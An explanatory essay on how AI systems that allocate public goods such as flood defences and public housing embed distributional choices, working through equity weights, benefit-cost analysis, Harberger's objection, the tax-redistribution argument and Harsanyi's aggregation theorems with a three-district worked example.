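# Equity weights and distributional objectives in AI systems that allocate public goods

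## How an objective function decides who gains and who loses

An equity weight is a number by which an analyst multiplies one person's or group's monetary gains and losses before adding them to everyone else's. It usually makes a dollar count for more when it goes to a poor household. Economists have written about such weights since the 1950s. *Cost-Benefit Analysis and Distributional Weights* (Adler, 2013) recounts that the World Bank applied them for a time and that the British government's manual for appraising public projects recommends them. Public agencies now give parts of this work to AI systems, which can help compare flood schemes, plan sea defences and order the queue for public housing. Whoever sets up such a system has to decide how one person's gain counts against another's loss, and often does so without noticing.

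An AI system's objective function, the quantity it maximises or minimises, determines who gains and who loses. Kasy (2024), in *The Political Economy of AI*, defines AI as the construction of systems that maximise a measurable objective. Kasy argues that because people have conflicting interests, almost any action such a system takes leaves some of them better off and others worse off, and a judgement about the whole society has to weigh these gains and losses against each other. *On the Meta-Design of Allocation Problems* (2026) presents a formal model of a planner with one scarce resource, data about the population, a limit on how many people can receive the resource, and a utility function that values each person's outcome with and without it. The planner's choice of outcome and utility function expresses the planner's goals.

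### Four jobs for AI in public allocation

Some systems only make predictions, such as how much damage a flood would do to a building or how likely a family is to lose its home, and officials act on them. In Kasy's notation, the designer of a predictor minimises the average loss E[l(g(X), Y)], where X is what the agency knows about a case, Y is the true outcome, g(X) is the prediction and l is the penalty for getting it wrong. Even this formula can favour one group. If the penalty is the squared error in dollars, a 10 per cent error on a house with $900 of yearly damage ($90) adds nine times as much to the loss as a 10 per cent error on a house with $300 ($30). Training then mostly improves accuracy for expensive houses.

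The choice of Y matters more. *Building Fairer Futures* (Le and Espinoza, 2024), a survey of nine government systems, describes how Nevada replaced its income-based formula for supplementary school aid with a commercial system that predicts which students are at risk of not graduating. The number of students who qualified fell from 288,000 to 63,000, and districts cut programmes and budgets. The predictions may have been good, but the risk of not graduating is not the same as poverty, so changing the target changed which students qualified for aid.

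Other systems rank cases, and the agency serves people from the top of the list until places run out. A typical objective is E[h(X) · (Y − c)], where h(X) is 1 for a person who receives the service and 0 for a person who does not, and c is the cost of serving one person. If Y measures how much a person would improve, the places go to those who would improve most. An agency can instead use a measure of need as Y, which gives the places to those in the worst position. American homelessness services put the most vulnerable households first, usually with a points score from a questionnaire, while medical triage often goes by expected improvement. Agencies can also rank whole areas. California's CalEnviroScreen scores census tracts by pollution and social disadvantage, and the top quarter get priority for climate money. Le and Espinoza cite an analysis of 2,007 tracts in which the "disadvantaged"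 label raised a tract's funding by 104 per cent, so a tract just below the cutoff stands to miss out on a lot of money.

A third use is to optimise plans for where to build, how high and in what order, and for how much water to release and when. In a study of adaptive seawalls for Manhattan, researchers used reinforcement learning, in which a program learns a course of action from the rewards that follow each step, to revise the design as new observations of sea-level rise came in. This cut the expected net cost by 6 to 36 per cent compared with conventional methods under a moderate emissions scenario. The saving is large, but the same total cost could result from many different divisions of the remaining damage between rich and poor blocks.

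Finally, an official can describe the cases to a language model and ask it to recommend or decide, in which case there may be no written objective. Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2025), in *Street-Level AI*, gave eight language models ten pairs of homeless households and asked which household in each pair should get transitional housing, the scarcer and more intensive service, while the other went to an emergency shelter. The prompt named no principle for choosing. When the prompt gave only each household's predicted risk of becoming homeless again, all the models but one tended to choose the lower-risk household. GPT-3.5-turbo chose the higher-risk household in 94 per cent of its decisions. An agency that switched to or from that model could therefore reverse its housing policy unintentionally.

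The same researchers had two small models each rank several hundred real households twice. The rank correlation between the two runs, which would be 1 for identical lists, was between 0.03 and 0.48. A follow-up with three small models, *Can LLMs Rank?* (Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues, 2026), separately measured whether a model's paired judgements contradict one another (A before B, B before C, C before A) and whether its overall ranking changes from run to run. The model that did best on one measure never did best on the other. The data were confidential and had to stay on local machines, so the models had only seven or eight billion parameters, and the figures are weak evidence about the largest models of late 2026. Better consistency would not settle the distributional question, because, as the researchers point out, their measures cannot detect a judge whose bias is perfectly consistent.

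Some evidence suggests that AI models have consistent leanings about what is fair. *Fair Like Us?* (2026) found that most models tested rated divisions as fair more often than people did when the divisions were envy-free, meaning that nobody would rather have another person's share, and less often when they met only weaker standards.

According to one American court, the agency remains responsible for the criterion. Collins (2026), in *Judge finds Trump's DOGE-led cancellation of humanities grants unconstitutional*, reported that the US government had cancelled more than 1,400 grants worth over $100 million. Officials had used ChatGPT to identify projects connected with diversity, equity and inclusion. Government lawyers argued that any viewpoint discrimination was ChatGPT's doing. Judge Colleen McMahon rejected this argument and called ChatGPT "the Government's chosen instrument".

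### Shared goods and scarce places

Economists use "public good" more narrowly than most people do, to mean something that one person can enjoy without leaving less for others and that is hard to keep anyone from using. A flood wall is the standard example, because it protects every house behind it, and protecting one house doesn't reduce the protection of the others. A place in public housing is a private good, because a household that moves in keeps another household out. When the state supplies such a good, economists call it a publicly provided private good.

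When AI systems allocate housing, an agency can compare people one at a time, but when they allocate flood walls, it has to choose between places. A wall protects everyone behind it, rich or poor, and no one else. *Private Benefits from Public Investment in Climate Adaptation and Resilience* uses repeat sales of the same American homes to estimate that levees raise home values by 3 to 4 per cent in the areas they protect and lower them by 1 to 5 per cent in nearby areas, where they make flooding worse.

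### Benefit-cost analysis and the Kaldor–Hicks test

Agencies already have an objective function for flood schemes, benefit-cost analysis, which adds up a project's benefits and costs in money and compares the totals. In theory, the benefit to each person is their willingness to pay, the most money they would give up to have the project. Analysts also use a related measure, the equivalent variation, which is the amount of money that would leave the person exactly as well off as the project would. In Kasy's example, someone who is indifferent between two apples and three euros has an equivalent variation of three euros for the apples.

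Flood agencies mostly count avoided damage. The US Army Corps of Engineers weighs construction and maintenance costs against avoided losses to property and to nationally important economic sectors, and it usually treats each dollar of benefit equally (Environmental Defense Fund, 2023). According to PreventionWeb's *Five recommendations for integrating equity into benefit-cost analysis for flood risk management*, the Corps then recommends the option with the largest return. McGee writes in *A Place Worth Protecting* that the Federal Emergency Management Agency's test for flood-mitigation money similarly measures mainly the physical risk to property.

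Rich people can pay more, so their preferences count for more when a policy is judged by total willingness to pay. Adler gives the example of a rule that reduces pollution. Richer residents would pay a lot for cleaner air, while poorer workers and consumers face lower wages or higher prices and would rather keep the money. The rule passes if the amount richer residents would pay is larger than the amount the poorer group would lose.

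The traditional defence of such a result is the Kaldor–Hicks test, which the economists Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks proposed in the late 1930s. A project passes if the winners gain enough that they could fully compensate the losers and still come out ahead, even if they never pay anything. The test is attractive because it does not seem to require comparing one person's well-being with another's. However, Tibor Scitovsky found in 1941 that a change and its reversal can both pass, so the test can contradict itself. Minken (2019), writing about transport projects, raises the more basic objection that the surpluses of very different travellers cannot be added without strong ethical assumptions. If so, the test still relies on a comparison between people, but does not make it explicit.

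### From money to well-being

The alternative is to make that comparison openly. Let u be a person's well-being, measured on the same scale for everyone, and c the person's yearly consumption. Marginal utility, MU, is the extra well-being from one more dollar. Economists usually assume it falls as people get richer. In Adler's example, another $100,000 would do much less for Bill Gates than for someone on an ordinary income.

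A social welfare function turns everybody's well-being into one score:

W = F(u₁, u₂, …, uₙ)

Adler uses an example with three people to show that changing F can reverse the ranking of two outcomes even when the facts stay the same. In outcome x, Jim, Sue and Laura have well-being of 10, 30 and 40. In outcome y, they have 11, 25 and 40. The utilitarian rule, which adds up well-being, ranks x higher, by 80 to 76. A rule that goes by the worst-off person ranks y higher, because Jim has 11 instead of 10.

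An equity weight carries such a rule back into money. If a project is worth a small amount Δcᵢ to person i, it raises that person's well-being by about MUᵢ × Δcᵢ. Multiply by the amount that one more unit of i's well-being adds to the score, and sum over everyone:

ΔW ≈ Σ wᵢ × Δcᵢ, where wᵢ = (∂F/∂uᵢ) × MUᵢ

The multiplier wᵢ is the equity weight. Under the utilitarian rule, ∂F/∂uᵢ equals 1 for everybody, so the weight is marginal utility. Other rules add a factor for people whose well-being is low. Ordinary benefit-cost analysis is the special case in which every wᵢ is 1.

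A utilitarian objective adds up well-being rather than money, so it favours poor people when distributing money, because an extra dollar improves their lives more. But it ignores how well-being itself is distributed. *Privacy, Prediction, and Allocation* (2026) adopts this objective for algorithms that allocate resources while protecting personal data, and concedes that it gives the same score to a world with half the population at 1 and half at 0 as to a world with everyone at 0.5. The choice was partly technical. Under the obvious alternatives, multiplying people's welfare together or maximising the lowest level, a single person at zero makes the whole score zero, which makes it hard to hide any one person's data. This is an understandable reason for a system to use a distributional rule, but it doesn't justify the rule itself.

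### Three districts and one flood scheme

Suppose an agency has designed a flood scheme for each of three districts, A, B and C, which have 1,000 households each. The schemes all cost the same, and the agency's budget covers only one. The benefit of a scheme is the reduction in expected annual damage, which is the average damage per year, with each possible flood weighted by its yearly probability.

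| District | Yearly consumption per household | Avoided damage per household, per year | Total avoided damage per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $120,000 | $900 | $900,000 |
| B | $60,000 | $550 | $550,000 |
| C | $30,000 | $300 | $300,000 |

Because the costs are equal, A ranks first on total benefit, benefit minus cost and benefit-cost ratio. It also passes the Kaldor–Hicks test, because households in A could pay each household in B $550 a year and each household in C $300, the full amount that the schemes in B and C would have saved them, and still keep $50 each. In practice, households in B and C get neither a wall nor a payment.

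Now suppose the physical danger is the same everywhere. Each scheme removes a 1-in-100 yearly chance of a flood that would ruin the same share of every home and its contents. The loss per household would be $90,000 in A, $55,000 in B and $30,000 in C, and the figures in the table are 1 per cent of those sums. A's whole lead then comes from its higher property values. C ranks last because its residents own less, even though they face the same flood risk and would lose the same share of what they own.

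The unweighted sum is therefore already a distributional rule, because it values a dollar in C the same as a dollar in A. C would rank above A if a dollar there counted for more than three times as much as a dollar in A, and B would rank above A at a little over 1.6 times. An agency can reject such weights, and some economists would, on the ground that taxes and benefits are a better way to help the poor. But rejecting them is still a decision about how much a dollar should count for different people. Kasy calls treating every euro equally, whether it belongs to a billionaire or a starving person, "very anti-egalitarian".

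Governments do not always apply the equal-dollar rule. Richer people will pay more to avoid a small risk of death, so textbook analysis using those figures would put hazardous sites in poor neighbourhoods. Adler notes that the US government instead uses one value of a statistical life for everyone. This single value has no basis in the theory of willingness to pay, but it gives poor people's lives a protection that the usual treatment of property does not give their homes.

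The practical effect of using an unweighted sum depends on who lives where. According to an essay in The Regulatory Review, benefit-cost analysis is a reasonable proxy for the utilitarian rule if income is spread in the same way among winners and losers. That condition does not hold in New York City, where *Socioeconomic distributional impacts of evaluating flood mitigation activities using equity-weighted benefit-cost analysis* finds that property buyouts and building retrofits have higher unweighted benefit-cost ratios for homes in richer census tracts, as in the three districts. The levee study found a partly different pattern. The gains in home values behind the levees were progressive, meaning that they favoured poorer households in relative terms, but the losses from diverted floodwater were regressive. An appraisal that counts only the avoided damage behind the levees omits those losses,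 whatever weights it uses.

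## Deciding whether distribution belongs in the objective

The agency in the three-district example can give a dollar of avoided damage more weight in district C than in district A, or it can weight every dollar equally and leave inequality to taxes and benefits. Equal weighting has serious defenders. Liscow and Sunstein (2024) note in *Efficiency vs. Welfare in Benefit–Cost Analysis* that when the US government proposed in 2023 to let agencies use equity weights, all the former presidents of the Society for Benefit-Cost Analysis opposed some of the changes, including those on equity.

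### Harberger's objection

The economist Arnold Harberger has argued since the 1970s that weights can justify very wasteful projects. In a hypothetical example from his *Introduction to Cost-Benefit Analysis* (2008), a project brings benefits of 500 to people whose dollars are weighted at 1.5 and imposes costs of 1,000 on people whose dollars are weighted at 0.5. The project passes because its weighted benefits of 750 exceed its weighted costs of 500, even though the losers lose twice as much money as the winners gain.

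In general, a project with benefits B and costs K passes if

w_G × B ≥ w_L × K, which is the same as K/B ≤ w_G/w_L

where w_G is the weight of the people who gain and w_L the weight of the people who pay. The ratio of the two weights is therefore also the most that the payers can lose for each dollar of benefit. Suppose marginal utility halves whenever income doubles, a common assumption known as logarithmic utility. A dollar then counts four times as much in C as in A, and a project could take up to $4 from households in A for every $1 of protection in C. Weights between 0.9 and 1.1 would avoid this problem, but Harberger points out that they would also redistribute very little.

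*On the Use of Distributional Weights in Social Cost-Benefit Analysis* (1980), a reply to Harberger, summarises his further objection that the same weights, applied to income tax, can imply marginal rates that fall as income rises, which the public thinks unfair. The rates fall because a higher rate on a low tax bracket discourages work only in that bracket but also collects money from everybody above it.

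Someone who believes that a dollar is worth four times as much in C may not mind paying $4 to deliver $1. The objection holds only if there is a cheaper way to help the same people, and the obvious candidate is giving them cash.

### Comparing a scheme with cash

Cash transfers also have costs. Harberger supposes that collecting a tax and paying the money out uses up a third of it, so taxpayers lose $1.50 for every $1 that arrives. If a scheme for C costs taxpayers K, taking the same K from them would deliver K/1.5 in cash. Both options take the same amount from the same taxpayers and benefit the same residents, so any weight on C applies to both and cancels out. The scheme is better for C only if its benefit is more than two thirds of its cost.

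The scheme for C avoids $300,000 of damage a year, or $300 for each of the 1,000 households. Here is the comparison for three possible costs:

| Yearly cost to taxpayers | Benefit-cost ratio | Avoided damage per household | Cash per household for the same cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| $400,000 | 0.75 | $300 | $267 |
| $450,000 | 0.67 | $300 | $300 |
| $500,000 | 0.60 | $300 | $333 |

At $500,000 the residents of C would be better off with the cash, however large their equity weight. At $400,000 they would be better off with the scheme, even though it fails an ordinary benefit-cost test.

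The two-thirds threshold holds only if K includes everything that taxpayers lose. As *The Marginal Cost of Public Funds* explains, raising another euro often costs the economy more than one euro because taxes affect what people buy and how much they work, though it can also cost less. *Efficiency without Apology* (2020) notes that analysts usually leave out this extra cost. An agency that compares benefits with the construction bill alone should therefore use a higher threshold. If the government has already raised the money, the tax burden is the same whether the agency spends the money on construction or cash transfers. In that case, if paying out the cash would lose only 10% of it, the scheme would need a benefit-cost ratio above 0.9.

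Cash also changes the choice between districts. The agency could build the scheme in A, tax each household there $450, and use the money to deliver $300 to each household in C. Households in C would be as well off as with their own scheme, and households in A would still be $450 ahead. Compensating B as well would be too expensive, because at $1.50 for each dollar delivered, the hypothetical payments in the Kaldor–Hicks test would cost $1,275 per household in A, more than the $900 each gains.

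All of this depends on somebody actually paying the cash.

### The argument for redistributing through taxes

Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979), in *Distributional Objectives Should Affect Taxes but Not Program Choice or Design*, prove a general version of the argument. In their model people differ in earning ability, the government can see only their incomes, and taxes discourage work. A programme gives a benefit worth b(z) to someone with income z. If the tax at that income was T(z), the government can replace it with

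T′(z) = T(z) + b(z)

The new tax takes back exactly what the programme gives people at each income. Everyone therefore faces the same choices, works the same amount and is as well off as before, while the government is richer by the programme's total benefits minus its costs. The government can do this with any programme, so the best programme leaves it the most money to share out. This is true for any social welfare function, including one that counts only the worst-off person.

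Kaplow and Shavell (1994) extend the argument to legal rules in *Why the Legal System Is Less Efficient than the Income Tax*. Suppose high earners pay 30 per cent income tax, and an inefficient legal rule moves another 1 per cent of their income to the poor. High earners then keep 69 cents of each extra dollar, as they would under an efficient rule and a 31 per cent tax. Their incentive to work is the same either way, but the inefficient rule also wastes resources. In the paper's longer example, courts set accident damages according to income, so rich people take too much care and poor people too little. This wastes $250 per person. An efficient rule with a steeper income tax leaves everyone as well off and raises $8,250 per person in tax instead of $8,000. The law professor Zachary Liscow points out that "legal rules" here include methods of benefit-cost analysis, so the argument also applies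 to a flood agency's objective function.

Under this argument, C's scheme must meet a higher standard to be preferred to cash. Harberger's $1.50 figure includes the harm taxes do to work incentives. If a scheme that favours low earners discourages work just as much, it has no advantage over cash in that respect, so its benefit-cost ratio must be closer to one.

Hemel (2025), in *Wealth, Schmealth, Welfare, and Schmelfare*, shows how an appraisal can leave out this effect. In his example, a regulation costs $9 to a person who earns $100,000 a year and is worth $11 to a person who earns nothing, so its net benefit is $2. Because its net benefits fall as income rises, the regulation works like a 0.02 per cent surtax, and on standard assumptions the high earner responds by earning $10 less. At a tax rate of 40 per cent the government loses $4, so the $2 gain becomes a $2 loss. An analyst who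 adds equity weights but leaves out the $4 counts the benefit of redistribution without its cost, and Hemel thinks an agency should count both or neither.

### What the tax argument assumes

Hylland and Zeckhauser assume that the government chooses programmes and taxes together, though they acknowledge that real governments make these decisions one at a time. Kaplow and Shavell assume that the legislature changes taxes when the agency changes its rule, but they do not need the existing tax system to be ideal. According to Hemel, an unweighted sum measures the effect on welfare correctly if taxes already redistribute the right amount, or if the legislature cancels any redistribution by the agency. Weighting relies on the legislature not reacting at all. If the legislature cancels part of the redistribution, weights exaggerate the effect on welfare.

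The model also assumes that people with the same income get the same benefit, which is false of flood walls. Two families may each live on $30,000 a year, one behind the wall and one outside it, and an income tax can't correct the difference between them. Hylland and Zeckhauser accept that their proof fails here and that a society which values equality should give up some total benefit to spread the rest more evenly. Doing so doesn't always favour the poor. In one of their examples, every programme reaches only half the people at each income. They would choose the programme that mainly benefits the rich, because rich people can better bear the risk of being left out, and use taxes to compensate the poor as a group.

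A tax rebate is a poor substitute for a wall for other reasons. A rebate for low-income households goes mostly to people who don't live on a flood plain. A flood in C costs a household $30,000, a full year's consumption, and $300 a year makes up for that risk only if the household can buy insurance at about that price. The legislature can also withdraw the rebate in its next budget, while the wall may stand for decades.

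Programmes whose value depends on how much free time people have are another exception. A reservoir with a beach is worth more to someone who works less, and the government can't observe leisure. But Kaplow and Shavell point out that the right correction depends on how the programme affects work, not on whether its users are rich or poor, so this exception is no argument for favouring C. In *Optimal Redistribution via Income Taxation and Market Design* (2025), Doligalski, Dworczak and colleagues reach a related result for price controls and in-kind transfers. They find that governments with a well-designed income tax should leave goods markets alone if differences in people's tastes meet certain conditions.

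Finally, the argument depends on people responding to a programme as they would to a tax. Hemel's example of a rule where they can't is one requiring more legroom on aircraft. It would help tall people, who earn more on average, but nobody can grow taller in response. Hemel doubts that many real rules are like this. A flood wall may come fairly close, since a resident of C who gets a raise keeps the protection. But it makes moving to a richer district a little less attractive, which is the kind of effect Hemel has in mind. A public housing queue that gives extra points for low income penalises a raise directly, so the tax argument is probably stronger there than for flood walls.

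### Who should set the values

Even if weights would improve decisions, it may be wrong for officials or engineers to choose them. Liscow (2023), in *Benefit-Cost Analysis & Equity*, quotes the economists Susan Dudley and Kip Viscusi, who want staff to present the evidence and "leave value judgments to politically accountable officials". Hemel adds that left-wing and right-wing governments would choose different weights, so each might undo the other's regulations. Flood works are harder to reverse than regulations, but a ranking program is much easier to change, because editing one parameter can reorder thousands of cases overnight.

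According to McGee, Harris County in Texas based 20 per cent of each flood project's score on the neighbourhood's social vulnerability after Hurricane Harvey. Critics in richer areas, whose projects moved down the list, complained that the county had brought social concerns into an engineering problem. Their objection was weak because the funding measure that voters had approved required an equitable process, and the county's elected governing body adopted the scoring. The objection would be much stronger against a contractor who put the same 20 per cent into a ranking program without telling anyone, or one who set every weight to one, since that is also a distributional choice.

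In *What is the general Welfare?*, Manski (2025) recalls Paul Samuelson's view that society, not the economist, should specify the social welfare function. In practice, legislatures rarely specify one, so economists have to guess what it is.

### The case for weights

Liscow and Sunstein argue that the Kaldor–Hicks idea of compensation has little relevance to public spending. A town that gets a levee doesn't repay the taxpayers, and the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) has no authority to make it. Legislatures usually don't step in either. American workers harmed by China's entry into the World Trade Organization received little compensation. When state courts ordered more money for poor school districts, the districts that lost out got nothing in return. Both worked on the 2023 revision of the federal guidance on spending appraisal, which allowed weights, so they are defending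 their own policy. Their examples put the burden of proof on anyone who relies on compensation, though they do not prove that it never happens.

Their other main point is that willingness to pay depends on ability to pay. In one of their examples, FEMA can spend $10 million to protect one of two groups of homes that would otherwise be destroyed. One group is 50 homes worth $210,000 each, in a community with household incomes of $150,000. The other is 100 homes worth $90,000 each, in a community with household incomes of $50,000. The unweighted benefits are $10.5 million and $9 million, so only the richer community's project passes a cost-benefit test. With logarithmic utility, and a weight of one at the median income of $75,000, a dollar has a weight of 0.5 in the richer community and 1.5 in the poorer one. The benefits become $5.25 million and $13.5 million, so only the poorer community's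 project passes. In a starker example from McGee, a $5 million sea wall passes the unweighted test if it protects ten $500,000 homes but fails if it protects forty-nine $100,000 homes.

Harberger's objection would not rule out either of the poorer communities' projects, because their unweighted ratios, 0.9 and 0.98, are well above two thirds. Many of the schemes in poor areas that fail on the unweighted sum may likewise be slightly too expensive for the property they protect, but still do more for residents than spending the same money on cash transfers that cost $1.50 per dollar delivered.

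*Efficient Welfare Weights* (Hendren 2019) argues that even someone who cares only about efficiency should give poor people's gains a higher weight. Hendren (2020) explains that the government pays more to deliver a dollar to a poor person than to a rich one, because lower taxes at the top tend to raise earnings, while extra transfers at the bottom can add to the government's costs. A project that gives a poor person a dollar directly avoids that extra expense. Liscow reports that, under the US tax system, this method gives a dollar at the tenth percentile of income 1.5 times the weight of a dollar at the ninetieth. Logarithmic utility would give it 13 times the weight.

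The gap changes which of the three districts wins. If a dollar counted 1.5 times as much in C as in A, C's $300 would count as $450 and A would still win with $900. With the logarithmic ratio of four, it would count as $1,200 and C would win. Someone who wants to defer to the legislature could treat 1.5 as the legislature's own judgment. Liscow thinks this misreads public opinion, because people judge each area of policy separately. They resist cash transfers because they feel that income is earned, but are more willing to pay for necessities. Hylland and Zeckhauser had suggested in 1979 that housing subsidies might be easier to win than cash grants, and Harberger also observes that taxpayers want housing money spent on housing. That weakens Harberger's own comparison, because if taxpayers will pay for a wall in C but not for a transfer to C, the residents who lose the wall won't get the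 cash.

Adler treats equity weights as a practical substitute for a full social welfare function. On that view, they only need to improve on counting all dollars equally, which is a modest requirement when taxes are unlikely to change in response.

### Reporting, weighting or constraining

An agency can keep the unweighted sum and report separately who gains and who loses. *Efficiency without Apology* recommends keeping weights out of a "core" analysis that measures efficiency alone. This avoids hiding a value judgement inside a total, and for a handful of large projects a minister can read the report and decide. However, US agencies had long been under federal guidance to analyse significant distributional effects, and Liscow and Sunstein know of no case in which they did so for spending. The OECD suggests that policymakers may not have asked for this information. Liscow adds that in US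 spending programmes, projects with a benefit-cost ratio below one get no further consideration, so a separate report can't change the decision.

Automation makes this problem worse because nobody reads a report on each of 5,000 cases, but software can easily produce a report on the whole list. The agency can rank the cases once with equal weights and once with equity weights, then publish which cases change places and how much each income group receives under each ranking. That works if an official then has the authority and time to change the rule.

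Weighting treats every case the same way and needs no such official for each one. A scheme for C moves up the list but does not automatically win. However, a mistaken weight affects every decision, and the data are often limited. Liscow and Sunstein's example assumes that homeowners receive the whole benefit. Where most residents rent, landlords may take part of it through higher rents, and a weight based on the residents' incomes will count the landlords' gain as a gain to poor households. Liscow and Sunstein also describe a simpler method, which is to value every home at the average. This would leave the three districts tied, since the schemes remove the same physical danger, but it would ignore real differences in what a flood destroys.

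Software will also accept a very wasteful project that a human reviewer would probably question. Equitable Growth (2025), a report from an American research organisation, recommends limiting weights to between 0.2 and 5. Even with those limits, a project could take $25 from the richest people to give $1 to the poorest. A better safeguard is to use the weights to rank only the schemes whose unweighted ratio is above the cash threshold. The system should send the rest to an official instead of rejecting them, because where nobody will pay the cash, a wasteful wall may be the only help C can get.

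The last option is to leave the weights equal but add a constraint, either a floor that everyone must reach or a quota that reserves a share of places or money. Legislators can write such a rule in plain words, and an auditor can check it without knowing about marginal utility. A floor suits things that people can't do without. Harberger opposes weights but supports something similar. In a scheme for the Philippines, projects that improved poor children's schooling earned a bonus of 50 per cent of the cost of moving a child from the prospects of the poorest tenth to those of the next tenth. The bonus shrank at each step up and stopped just above the middle of the income distribution. Harberger justifies the bonus by what taxpayers want for poor families, not by how much the families value it.

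The tax argument also applies to constraints, because Hylland and Zeckhauser's proof covers a government that only wants to guarantee everyone a minimum level of well-being. A floor can also be more wasteful than a weight, because it sets no limit on what the agency must spend to bring the last household up to it. A quota also sets no explicit trade-off between distribution and total benefit, and the weight it implies changes with the budget and the list of cases.

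The wording of a constraint also matters. Manski shows that when groups respond differently to a medical treatment, treating them at equal rates produces unequal health. Similarly, an agency can't always give districts both equal spending and equal remaining flood risk. Manski also points out that equality between groups is compatible with any amount of inequality within them, so a quota for poor districts could go entirely to their richest streets. Quotas work best when there are many similar units to allocate, as in public housing. When there is money for only one flood scheme, reserving a share for C means choosing C.

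## Adding up well-being: Harsanyi's theorems and their limits

An agency that decides to use equity weights still has to choose the social welfare function behind them. The simplest candidate is the utilitarian rule, which adds up everyone's well-being. Jeremy Bentham advocated this rule, but Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, finds no attempt in Bentham's work to justify adding well-being over combining it in other ways. The economist John Harsanyi offered two justifications in the 1950s, both of which start from how people choose between gambles.

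### Measuring utility with gambles

Both arguments use expected utility theory, which John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern formalised in the 1940s. Suppose a household on a flood plain could end up with a rebuilt home, a patched-up home or no home. Let the rebuilt home have a utility of 1 and no home a utility of 0. If the household finds the patched-up home exactly as good as a gamble with an 80 per cent chance of the rebuilt home and a 20 per cent chance of no home, the patched-up home has a utility of 0.8.

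This works if the household's preferences meet four conditions, the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. It can compare any two gambles. Its rankings don't go round in circles. If it prefers one gamble to another, it still does after the same chance of a third gamble goes into both. And no outcome is so good or so bad that even a tiny chance of it outweighs everything else. The utility of a gamble is then the average utility of its outcomes, weighted by their probabilities:

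U = p₁U(x₁) + … + pₖU(xₖ)

The choice of endpoints was arbitrary. Multiplying U by a positive number or adding a constant gives a new scale that describes the same choices equally well, as Fahrenheit and Celsius describe the same temperatures. This freedom causes most of the trouble when the analyst later has to add one household's utility to another's.

### The impartial observer

Harsanyi (1953), in *Cardinal Utility in Welfare Economics and in the Theory of Risk-taking*, a note of two pages, deals with bias in judgements about how to distribute income. A poor person who recommends helping the poor may just be following self-interest. The same recommendation is more convincing from someone who doesn't know whether they will be rich or poor, and who has an equal chance of ending up in anyone's place. In later versions the observer also takes on the tastes of the person whose place they get,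 so an observer who lands in district C ranks outcomes as a resident of C would. If the observer's preferences satisfy the axioms, the value of a policy is the average of everyone's utility:

W = (1/n)(U₁ + U₂ + … + Uₙ)

In the three-district example, the observer has a one-in-three chance of living in each district. Suppose again that utility is logarithmic, so a household with yearly consumption c has utility ln c. Its marginal utility is then 1/c, so a small yearly saving raises its utility by the saving divided by c.

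| District | Avoided damage as a share of consumption | Equity weight | Unweighted total | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.75% | 0.5 | $900,000 | $450,000 |
| B | 0.92% | 1 | $550,000 | $550,000 |
| C | 1.00% | 2 | $300,000 | $600,000 |

Each weight is a household's marginal utility divided by that of a household in B, so a dollar in B counts as one dollar. A different reference income would multiply all three totals by the same factor and would not change their order.

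C now ranks first and A last, the reverse of the unweighted order, even though the observer has no special concern for equality. But C's lead over B is small. If the engineers found that the scheme in C avoided less than $275 of damage per household, B would rank first.

The philosopher John Rawls used a similar device, the "veil of ignorance", to reach a different rule. Mongin and Pivato (2018), in *Social Evaluation under Risk and Uncertainty*, trace the difference to Rawls's refusal to assign probabilities to the places an observer might occupy. Rawls concluded that the observer would judge each option by its worst position, a rule called maximin. Both rules choose C here, but maximin would still choose C if C's scheme saved each household only one dollar.

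Mongin and Pivato raise two further problems. First, an observer who sets aside all their own preferences has also given up much of what makes them a particular person, so it is unclear whose judgement the result is. Second, the axioms allow many attitudes to risk, so two observers who satisfy them can rank policies differently, and the thought experiment gives no reason to prefer one observer to the other.

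### The aggregation theorem

Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, restates the observer argument and adds a second one that needs no imaginary person. It has three assumptions:

- Each individual's preferences over gambles satisfy the expected-utility axioms.
- Society's ranking of the same gambles satisfies them too.
- If every individual is indifferent between two gambles, so is society. Economists call this Pareto indifference.

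It follows that society's utility is a weighted sum of individual utilities, plus a constant:

W = a₁U₁ + a₂U₂ + … + aₙUₙ + b

*Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, 2025) gives a proof that requires little more than averages. The version below uses one household from A and one from C. Each household's utility runs from 0 for its worst outcome to 1 for its best. S(a, c) is society's utility when the households from A and C have utilities a and c, respectively, and S(0, 0) = 0.

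1. Toss a coin. On heads, the households get outcomes worth a and c to them. On tails, both get their worst outcomes.
2. Now toss a coin under different terms. On heads, the household from A gets its outcome worth a and the other gets its worst. On tails, the household from C gets its outcome worth c and the other gets its worst.
3. Under either set of terms, each household has a 50 per cent chance of its good outcome and a 50 per cent chance of its worst. Both households are indifferent between the two sets of terms, so society must be indifferent as well.
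4. Society's utility for a coin toss is the average of the two results. So ½S(a, c) + ½S(0, 0) = ½S(a, 0) + ½S(0, c), which means that S(a, c) = S(a, 0) + S(0, c).
5. By the way its scale works, the household from A is indifferent between its outcome worth a and a gamble with probability a of its best outcome. If the household from C has its worst outcome throughout, it is indifferent too. Society must agree, so S(a, 0) = a × S(1, 0). By the same reasoning, S(0, c) = c × S(0, 1).
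6. Put these together, and S(a, c) = S(1, 0) × a + S(0, 1) × c. The two weights are S(1, 0) and S(0, 1).

Most of the controversy is about steps 3 and 4. Someone who dislikes unequal results will want society to prefer the coin in step 1, which always leaves the two households in similar positions, to the coin in step 2, which always leaves one far behind. The economist Peter Diamond criticized the averaging in step 4 because it makes society indifferent to whether everyone had a fair chance.

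The proof also requires that each household's outcome can vary separately. Two neighbours behind one flood wall are either both protected or both exposed, so no agency could set up these gambles for them. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk reply that ethical theory can consider merely possible cases. Other proofs avoid the requirement, but then more than one set of weights may fit the same social ranking.

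Pareto indifference allows negative weights. A planner who gave every person a weight of −1, and so preferred lower total well-being, would satisfy it. A stronger condition, strict Pareto, requires society to prefer an option that is better for someone and worse for nobody. S(1, 0) must then be greater than S(0, 0), so the first person's weight must be positive, and the same reasoning applies to everyone else. The weights can still be very unequal. A planner who weighted households in A a thousand times as heavily as households in C would meet every condition of the theorem.

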